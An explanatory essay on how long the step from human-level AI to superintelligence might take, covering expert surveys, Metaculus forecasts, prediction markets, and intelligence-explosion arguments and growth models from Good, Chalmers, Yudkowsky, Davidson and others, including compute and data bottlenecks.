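Far fewer surveys ask how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. The oldest useful one is by Müller and Bostrom, who approached 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. The median estimates were a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom defined superintelligence as machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

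That 75% depends heavily on who replied. The biggest group, 72 people who had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford, gave median probabilities of 15% for superintelligence within two years of AGI and 90% within thirty. Müller and Bostrom had organised one of those conferences and hosted the other, and 65% of the people they asked there answered. The medians were 10% and 60% among 43 people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, 5% and 55% among 26 members of a Greek AI association (about a tenth of its membership), and 5% and 50% among 29 of the most-cited AI authors. Without the AGI conference group, the survey would have put superintelligence within thirty years of AGI at only slightly more likely than not. All four groups thought a gap of under two years improbable.

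Ten years after Müller and Bostrom's survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. The medians were 10% and 60%. In 2016 they had been 10% and 50%, so the two-year median was unchanged despite the rise of large language models. Both definitions are stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, since HLMI now has to cover every task and the superior AI has to excel at all professions instead of most.

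Respondents to the same survey also rated the argument for an "intelligence explosion". The argument is that once AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up further improvements, and this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" (41% to 60%) of being broadly correct. Yet the median chance of a dramatic increase in the pace of technology within two years of HLMI was only 20%. Many researchers seem readier to accept the reasoning than to expect such a quick result. The two answers can both hold, because the loop might take three or four years to get going, or might start only in some of the cases where the argument is sound.

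The Metaculus crowd gives much shorter gaps when it answers the question from casens, which counts the months from weak AGI.

| Date of snapshot | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 283 | 12.1 months | 42.2 months | 141.6 months |
| July 2025 | 320 | 8.2 months | 29.9 months | 120 months |
| October 2025 | 332 | 9.5 months | 32.8 months | 135 months |
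| Second half of 2026 | 357 | 8.5 months | 28.1 months | 117 months |

The median forecast for the gap between AGI and superintelligence has fallen by a third in about two years, with most of the drop before July 2025, but the spread has hardly changed. The latest figures give a 25% chance that the gap is under nine months and a 25% chance that it is nearly ten years or more. In July 2025, forecasts on casens's question gave a 12% chance of a gap of more than fifty years, which lowers the chance of superintelligence even within a century.

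The Metaculus crowd's median of 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligence puts the chance of a gap shorter than two years somewhat under one half. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI, a far more advanced system than weak AGI. Starting from a more advanced system should make the wait shorter, so the two groups disagree by more than the raw numbers show. The survey's date doesn't explain much of the disagreement, because the Metaculus forecast has not changed enough since 2024.

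### Do the crowd's answers fit together?

Metaculus's median forecasts for weak AGI, general AI and the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, shown on the same page in the second half of 2026, seem inconsistent. The median for weak AGI was 3 September 2027, and adding the median gap of 28.1 months gives superintelligence in early January 2030. The median for general AI was later, on 8 November 2030, though a superintelligence would presumably also be a general AI. The mismatch was much larger in October 2025, when the same sum put superintelligence in the spring or summer of 2030, more than three years before the median date for general AI, October 2033.

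Some of this comes from adding medians, which tends to give too early a date. A fairer test is the chance of superintelligence by 8 November 2030, the median date for general AI. This calculation assumes that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when weak AGI arrives. Weak AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 3 September 2027, which would leave at least 38 months. Interpolating between the quartiles gives just under a 60% chance that the gap is that short. Weak AGI has another 25% chance of arriving between September 2027 and November 2029, with perhaps a 45% chance that the gap fits into the remaining time. Later arrivals add about one percentage point, for a total of a little over 40%.

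That is below 50%, so the forecasts don't strictly contradict each other. But if every superintelligence counts as a general AI, then superintelligence also exists in about four-fifths of the cases where general AI exists by November 2030, and general AI would hardly ever exist for long without it. If superintelligence also tends to follow sooner when general AI arrives early, as the evidence for 2027 suggests, the median for superintelligence moves back towards January 2030 and the forecasts contradict each other again.

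The definitions explain part of the poor fit. General AI must have robotic skills, so a superintelligence confined to computers could in principle arrive first. Weak AGI must be able to finish a video game from 1984. AI companies have little reason to make their best models do that, so the milestone could stay unmet while AI becomes far more capable at everything else. Someone who expects this will give a late date for weak AGI and a short gap after it, and neither number will be a good measure of how fast AI is improving.

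The questions also drew different groups of forecasters. Only 357 people have answered the question about the gap, a fifth as many as have answered the others, and they may be the ones who take superintelligence most seriously. Metaculus doesn't require forecasters to keep their answers consistent or up to date. In October 2025, its median wait from weak AGI to a "superintelligent oracle", a machine that answers questions, was 22.4 months, compared with 32.8 months on casens's question. That order makes sense if an oracle is easier to build, but the upper quartile for the oracle was 159 months, two years longer than for superintelligence. The 240 people forecasting the oracle probably included a larger share of sceptics.

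So the crowd's gap shouldn't be added to its date for general AI, and adding it to the date for weak AGI makes sense only if those odd criteria track real ability. The 28-month figure is most useful as a sign that a few hundred interested people expect a gap of a couple of years and would not be surprised by ten.

### Why do the groups disagree?

Superforecasters on the 2026 panel expected AI's abilities to advance faster than the experts did, despite superforecasters' reputation for being sceptical about AI. Their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', and they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030.

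Forecasters in a small pilot study mostly doubted that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked eight experts, who had experience of AI research or of forecasting AI progress, and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

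The participants then answered again, supposing that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Most of the disagreement had been about whether AI would get that good in time. Supposing better-than-human scores on an existing test of day-long research tasks changed few forecasts, because many participants already expected AI to reach them by 2027. Under the stronger assumption that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the participating experts thought a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

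The experts and superforecasters disagreed sharply about what a tripling in the speed of AI progress would do to the world. For extreme events such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, compared with less than 0.5% among the superforecasters. The gap remained when they supposed that AI progress had become three or even ten times faster. The experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to limit the effects. Superforecasters earned their records on questions where dramatic change was rare. Expecting little change works well in most years, but it would mislead them if AI turns out to be an exception. Eighteen people are too few to settle whether it is, and METR calls the results suggestive.

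People who work at AI companies are harder to survey. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research. But they disagreed about when it would happen and how fast, and the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth.

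Company researchers use models before anyone else does, which may account for some of this. Of the 25 people interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves. If they are right, outsiders' forecasts will lag further behind as AI improves. But self-selection has the same effect, because someone who thinks AGI is close has more reason to join a company that is trying to build it, and staff who own shares have a financial reason to believe in the company's product. The interviews can't separate these explanations. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they recruited through personal contacts and recommendations.

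The researchers who answered Grace and colleagues had all published at leading venues, but they may not have thought about AGI for longer than the few minutes the survey took. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. In all three surveys, people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who had taken theirs in North America, which suggests that the answers didn't come only from technical knowledge.

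### Why markets price superintelligence poorly

In prediction markets, people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. Traders can profit from correcting mistakes, which should make the forecasts more accurate, but markets on this subject have little trading. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and closes in 2100. It has only about two dozen traders, who use play money, and shows an expected date of 2036. That date is a mean, so a few very late dates can push it well past the median.

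A market also needs an agreed way to decide who won. In another Manifold market, traders bet on whether superintelligence will follow AGI within six months, and regular polls of the site's users determine when AGI has arrived. AGI is deliberately left undefined in the polls, except that a "weak" system needn't be able to move physical objects. When the market opened, a third of respondents thought weak AGI already existed. Traders are betting on what other users will say, so they could lose even if they are right about AI.

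Real money would bring other problems. At 4% interest, a dollar guaranteed in 2100 is worth less than six cents today, so the price of a contract that runs until then can't be read directly as a probability. A shorter deadline mostly removes that difficulty, but people who bet on superintelligence would still collect their winnings in a world that contains it. A trader might give superintelligence a 10% chance by the end of next year and think that in half of those cases she would be dead or money would be worthless. She should then pay no more than about five cents for a contract that promises a dollar if it arrives, and anyone who reads that price as a probability will think she gives it a 5% chance.

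Interest rates can also keep a price too high. Suppose superintelligence by the end of next year were impossible, but the contract still cost three cents. A trader who bet against it would put up 97 cents to earn three, a return of about 3% for the year. A savings account at 4% pays better, so traders have no reason to push the price down to zero.

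## Why might superintelligence follow AGI quickly?

The usual reason for expecting a short gap is that building AI is a cognitive task. An AI that is good at cognitive tasks can help build a better AI, which can help build a better one still. The length of the gap then depends on how long each round of improvement takes and whether the gains shrink as the easy ideas run out.

### The original argument

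The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, was the first to set out this argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine would be better at it than the people who designed it. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, and so on. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He wrongly expected such a machine by 2000, but he also guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's AI systems are artificial neural networks.

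Good's argument starts with a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything, which is already a superintelligence, so it doesn't explain the step from AGI to superintelligence. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers adds the earlier steps by dividing the argument into three premises. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The extension premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and the amplification premise is that this will soon lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The AI Futures Project's definition of ASI falls between these last two levels, so the step from AGI to ASI covers the extension premise and part of the amplification premise.

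By "soon after" Chalmers means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would be reasonable too. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still expect a gap of twenty years. He assumes that no disaster, loss of interest or deliberate ban prevents it, and he thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of will to continue.

He supports the extension premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer isn't extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is much more likely to be extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train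 the system for longer. Today's leading AI systems all come from machine learning, so the premise is easier to believe now than it was in 2010. Anyone who rejects it has to argue that progress will stop at the human level, which AI has already passed in chess and in parts of mathematics.

The amplification premise is harder to defend. Chalmers imagines a series of AIs, each designing a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed proportion. Enough steps will reach any level of intelligence. The argument requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each AI is 10% more intelligent than its designer, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, even an infinite number of generations adds only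 about 21%.

Chalmers takes diminishing returns seriously but doubts that they would stop the process. He argues that small differences in human ability can make a huge difference to what people design. His example is Turing, whose designs led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to nothing important. But this is one striking case, and Turing worked when the easiest discoveries in computing had not yet been made.

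Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it doesn't give a date. Forty-nine generations would take about twelve years at three months each, but less than two years at two weeks each. To get short generations, Chalmers must also assume that the AIs will run on hardware much faster than human brains.

Chalmers's argument works even if intelligence isn't a single thing, as long as some skill, such as programming, helps to create AIs with more of that skill. But then only that skill and the abilities that tend to accompany it are sure to grow explosively. A company might end up with an AI that programs far better than any human but is mediocre at medicine, and that AI would not be a superintelligence. Chalmers answers that an AI that is superb at designing AIs needn't be a good doctor if it can design one that is. This seems plausible, although the designer would still need some way to tell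 good medical advice from bad.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the proportionality thesis as a question about investment. An AI can use its intelligence to become more intelligent, by improving its own algorithms or getting more computing power. How quickly its intelligence grows depends on the size of the return and how soon the AI can reinvest it.

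He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

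Yudkowsky uses k to sort opinions about AI, without claiming that minds behave like uranium. If k is well below 1, a self-improving AI soon gets stuck, because each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. If k is just above 1, AI grows in roughly the way the world economy does. He attributes something like this view to the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's model of an economy run by copied human minds, output doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. If k is far above 1 and the delays are short, an AI can rewrite its software and rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky expects this explosive case, but he is unsure whether reaching superintelligence would take years, days or even seconds.

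Much of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the fossil record doesn't suggest that each successive improvement took ten times as long as the one before. Our ancestors' brains also grew as they became more efficient. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, evolution would have kept the same abilities and shrunk the brain to save energy. Natural selection had no foresight and could not use the cleverer brains to plan the next improvement. Yudkowsky expects an AI to improve much faster because it could use each gain to look for the next one.

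This is good evidence against a barrier just below the human level, but weaker evidence about speed. What is difficult for evolution may be easy for engineers, and vice versa. Humans may also owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to language, which lets them accumulate knowledge over generations. That would be a one-time gain, and an AI trained on human writing already benefits from it. Yudkowsky replies that it would be strange if every such threshold lay in the past, when people still can't rewrite their own brains or copy a skill from one head to another. He admits that his model supports only vague, qualitative predictions.

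Yudkowsky also thinks Good's starting point is much higher than necessary. An AI as good at computer science as the mathematician John von Neumann, but faster and able to work on many things in parallel, would be enough to start an explosion if one is possible at all. His median guess was that a much less capable AI would be enough. Such an AI might still be bad at persuading people, for example. If he is right, the process could begin with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) or even an Automated Coder, and some of the progress toward superintelligence would happen before anyone had an AGI.

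### The advantages of being software

An AI no cleverer than a good human researcher would still have some large advantages, including speed. Human neurons fire only around a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second involves at most about a hundred steps in sequence, however many neurons work in parallel. A computer processor can perform billions. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, since a single thought may take a great many of the processor's steps. Speed is still valuable, because discoveries build on each other. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. For the same reason, as Yudkowsky points out, a hundred people working for one year can't match ten people working for ten years.

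Software is also easy to copy. It takes decades to raise and educate a scientist, and nobody can duplicate one. A company with one AI system that was good at AI research could run as many copies as its chips allowed, day and night, all working on improving AI.

The copies could also pool what they learn. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. The team played far better than its best members, but Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky thinks the team lost partly because the players had to explain their ideas to each other in words. Copies of an AI might instead transfer skills or half-finished analyses directly. The example is weaker than it looks because Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in a note.

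Yudkowsky thinks that adding more minds helps less than making them bigger or faster, and that improving their design helps most. He thinks this partly because science has not sped up much despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. He mostly blames human bureaucracy, which AIs might avoid. But if research can't make use of that many workers, a million AI researchers won't speed it up much either. Faster thinking can also be held back by a shortage of equipment. Astronomers who worked twice as fast would mainly spend more of their time waiting for telescopes, and AI researchers already have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

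### The feedback loop as an equation

A simple growth equation makes the disagreement more precise. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much it can do with a given set of chips, and let R be the amount of research going into improving it. Then

growth rate of S ∝ Rᵃ / Sᵇ

where the growth rate is a percentage per year and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent a measures how much extra research helps. If a is 1, doubling the research doubles the growth rate, while duplicated work would make a lower. The exponent b measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

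While people do the research, R depends mainly on hiring. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips, so R is proportional to S. The growth rate is then proportional to Sᵃ⁻ᵇ, and each doubling of S takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before. The doublings therefore speed up if a is greater than b, slow down if a is less than b, and come at a steady pace if the two are equal.

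The table shows what happens when a is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9 hours | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 71% | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1 | 100% | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 119% | nearly 2½ years | 12 years |

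The first row, in which ideas never get harder to find, has the same pattern as an argument in a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes. Yudkowsky supposed that computer speed doubles with every two years of research. Once AIs do the research, each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, then six months, then three months. The total approaches four years, by which time speed would be infinite. By 2013 Yudkowsky had given up this version because he had come to expect better algorithms to matter more than faster chips.

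With b at 0.5, the equation also makes S infinite, after about 20.5 months. This can't happen in practice, because no program can do better than make perfect use of its chips, so improvements must eventually become harder to find and b must rise. Delays would interfere well before that. In the equation the tenth doubling takes eight days, but training a large AI system from scratch takes months. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) name training time and the cost of experiments as two serious bottlenecks. They think there may be ways around both, so the loop could keep accelerating even without more chips. Still, the equation is a better guide to the first few doublings than to the tenth.

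Nobody knows how many doublings lie between AGI and superintelligence, and the value of b matters more if there are many. If three are enough, they take 13 months with b at 0.5 and 22 months with b at 1.25, so the gap is short either way, provided the first doubling takes only six months. If ten are needed, they take 20 months with b at 0.5 and 12 years with b at 1.25.

### Estimates of the returns

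In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated r, which is roughly the number of times that software doubles in quality when the research behind it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. They based their estimate mainly on how quickly the computing power that AI systems need for the same performance has fallen. Their central figure was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

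Different values in that range imply very different timelines. If a is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 15 months at the top of the range, a little over three years at the central figure, and almost 9,000 years at the bottom. The wait wouldn't be that long in practice, because companies would build more chips in the meantime, but the evidence from past progress doesn't settle whether the loop would speed up or fade away.

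Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time. For comparison, three years before December 2026, the leading public model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Another advance of that size, starting from AGI, might or might not be enough to reach superintelligence.

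Their model also needs an estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They got one largely by asking people to guess how much more efficient than the human brain software could become. In a discussion of the paper, Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range they used, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

If the software loop fades, AI could still speed up its own development by designing better chips, and later by running the factories that make them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect these loops to start more gradually but think they could eventually become very fast. The gap between AGI and superintelligence might then last for years, even though progress was accelerating by the end.

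### Acceleration through research taste

The AI Futures Project instead focuses on how research taste drives the loop. An AI company has a limited number of chips for experiments, so once AI has automated the coding, speeding up the coding further helps less and less. Better research taste still helps, because it gets more progress out of the same chips, and some of that progress improves the AI's taste again.

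This is enough to keep progress accelerating if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose the next doubling of AI capability needs 50% more research progress than the last one. If the improved AI gets twice as much out of each experiment, the doubling takes 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75%, as long as the last. If it gets only 30% more, the doubling takes 1.5 ÷ 1.3, or about 115%, as long. The forecasters call it a "taste-only singularity" when better taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last.

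Only 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings met this condition, which makes a short gap look less likely than Davidson and Houlden's earlier range for r does. If the probability is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, r has about a 58% chance of being above 1. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because r reflects software progress from every source and not just from taste. Both are also uncertain. Some of the AI Futures Project's settings are intuitive guesses, and Kokotajlo, who considers its model the best available, trusts it less on the speed of takeoff than on the date of AGI.

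### Gradual does not mean slow

Good and Yudkowsky both describe a fairly sudden change. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for a more gradual one. A slightly worse version of AGI is easier to build than AGI itself, so somebody will probably build it first, and it would already transform the world almost as much. Christiano therefore expected AI to change the economy radically before superintelligence existed, and thought it unlikely that one small group would suddenly leap ahead of everyone else.

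Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be fast, since doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, while the world economy has recently grown by about 3%. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about the debate.

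Christiano's test also measures economic growth, not the time between AGI and superintelligence. If a superintelligence appeared in 2027 and doubled world output within a year, the takeoff would almost certainly count as fast, because today's AI has come nowhere near doubling world output. But if the superintelligence took many years to spread through the economy, output might double over four years before it doubled in one. The takeoff would then count as slow, even if superintelligence had arrived only a few months after AGI.

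Progress can be gradual, meaning without sudden jumps, and still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but gradual in the sense that any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height. The post is about an earlier model of Davidson's, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. In the feedback equation with b at 0.5, software also improves without jumps, but it still becomes a thousand times better in 20 months.

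Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most about what happens before AGI. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to get stuck without outside help or to break through into rapid growth, with little in between. So far, events have fit Christiano's view of a more gradual speedup better. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was already speeding up its own development in 2026, while people were still directing the research. The first doubling after AGI would therefore start from a faster pace, so the earlier speedup doesn't make a long gap between AGI and superintelligence more likely.

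## What could stretch the gap to years or decades?

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI can match top human researchers, the chips one developer already has could run the equivalent of millions of them, if such AI needs about as much computing power as today's models. These AI researchers could still make slow progress if they spent most of their time waiting for things that more thinking can't supply, such as chips for experiments, data from the outside world or the end of a training run. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, think AI could overcome these obstacles, but they describe the evidence as mixed and sometimes indirect.

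### Experiments need chips

AI research involves a lot of trial and error. Researchers think of a change to how a model learns, train a model that way and see whether it does better, and every attempt uses chips. Economists often describe work that needs two inputs with the Cobb-Douglas formula. If labour and computing power matter equally, it is

progress = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

where "progress" is the speed at which the software improves. Ten times the labour on the same chips gives about 3.2 times the progress, and a hundred times the labour gives ten times. In the feedback equation, this halves a, the exponent on research. A loop with a at 1 and b at 0.5, where each doubling took 71% as long as the last, would then run at a steady pace.

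If AI research depends more on compute than on labour, the feedback loop of AI improving AI fades. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest an exponent of about two thirds for compute, which leaves one third for labour. That cuts the returns on extra AI researchers to about a third of what they would otherwise be and puts r below 1, too low to sustain the loop.

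The Cobb-Douglas formula still has no ceiling, because enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. A more general formula adds the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces the other:

progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves only the compute term, which limits how fast progress can get. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes as labour grows with a fixed supply of chips.

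| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The third row is close to an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which the research group Epoch AI has used to argue that a software-only explosion would soon stall. But the ceiling also depends on the assumed weights of one half. With σ at 0.71, giving compute a weight of two thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8. Giving it a weight of one tenth, which might be right if companies already have more chips than their researchers can use well, raises the ceiling to 316.

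### Why the estimates of substitution conflict

Nobody has a good measurement of σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more computing power per employee the companies used as wages rose relative to the price of computing. A strong response suggests that chips and people can substitute for each other. They estimated σ at 2.58, high enough that a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

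Then they assumed instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, since an experiment on a small model may reveal little about the largest ones. In that case, the input that matters is research compute divided by the compute in a full training run. The same data now gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

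The two results conflict because computing power became cheaper while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. Companies were spending a growing share of their money on compute rather than wages. If they wanted raw computing power, its price was falling fast and they bought so much more of it that it looks like a good replacement for people. If they wanted frontier-sized experiments, they kept spending more even though growing models pushed the price up faster than wages, which suggests their researchers couldn't do without the experiments.

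The data are too poor to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The first estimate isn't solid either, because it fell from 2.58 to below 1 (0.89) when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way.

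Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies would ideally give their teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. It would be much cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers some evidence against the pessimistic version. Over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer frontier-sized experiments. If those experiments were essential, algorithms should have improved more slowly, but apparently they didn't. Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips, so both inputs can grow together. The manufacturing estimates come from data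 in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would mean that the shortage of chips matters little at first and a lot later. It tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. Getting from AGI to superintelligence might take a much smaller increase. Even with a ceiling of six times today's pace, progress that would now take ten years would take only twenty months, as long as ideas didn't get harder to find. With a ceiling of twice today's pace, it would take five years.

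### Work that AI still can't do

Human researchers might be the bottleneck instead. If AI does nine tenths of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes only ten times faster. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) works out what it takes to escape this limit. AI has to keep taking over the remaining human tasks, and it has to need less computing power, so that a fixed stock of chips can do them all. Progress on one can't make up for a lack of the other. For example, he suggests that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

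For progress to keep accelerating, each of these two kinds of progress has to more than double whenever total research effort doubles. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of effort brings 3.45 doublings in the range of tasks AI can do and 1.07 in efficiency, but the plausible range for each extends well below 1. When he drew values at random from these ranges, progress kept accelerating in 49% of cases. The share was zero in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out chips for experiments, so the true chance would be lower if those are scarce.

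### Skill outside AI research needs data

The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from a SAR to TED-AI as more of the same research, although a SAR need only be good at AI research and TED-AI has to match top experts at nearly everything. In the blog post *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that people who expect superintelligence later usually dispute this. They think the step depends on data from other fields, which faster AI research doesn't provide. Tadepalli finds this plausible but hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

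AI improves fastest when a computer can check its answers, as with a proof or a program. Progress in biology may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive, as Chan and colleagues note, and it may take years to learn whether a company's strategy was a good one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which do the rest of the economy's work. Because only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research, algorithms could improve faster and faster while the broad abilities lag behind.

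This objection applies more to the wait for AGI than to the gap after it. An AI that excels at AI research but is mediocre at most other things isn't an AGI yet. Once a company has an AGI, it has already found enough data to reach human level in nearly every field, and the remaining difficulty is going beyond what any person can demonstrate.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answered this kind of criticism in late November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He agrees that today's models are worse than people at almost everything and do best where the results can be checked. But he argues that AI research has many checkable measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. An AI that can improve results on these measures will, in his view, find better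 ways to learn, and those tend to work in other fields too. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was first developed for translation but also works well for generating images. Developers first got reasoning models to work on school mathematics and simple coding, and people now use them for much else.

Patel also helped to run a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. This supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because most of the improvement came from filtering data better and generating synthetic data, and machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in any other field.

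Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game. Patel's measures work well for testing how fast a model learns, but they don't test whether it has good judgment about, say, a merger. His historical examples are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the transformer still needed vast numbers of images before it could generate them. His argument depends on AI researchers finding methods that learn from far less data.

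In a later post about data, Forethought expects advances in learning algorithms to carry over from one task to another. A network that has learned chess is bad at Go, but the same learning algorithm can master both games. If an algorithm learned as efficiently as humans do, an AI would need no more examples of a job than a trainee sees, and companies could collect those in a few months.

The post acknowledges two obstacles. First, companies now improve their data partly by paying experts for demonstrations, and OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models. Above human level there are no experts to copy, so AI would have to make better examples itself, perhaps by thinking for longer or by setting itself problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Second, AI learned today's research methods from millions of posts and programs that people wrote,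 but it would have no such examples for a method it had just invented.

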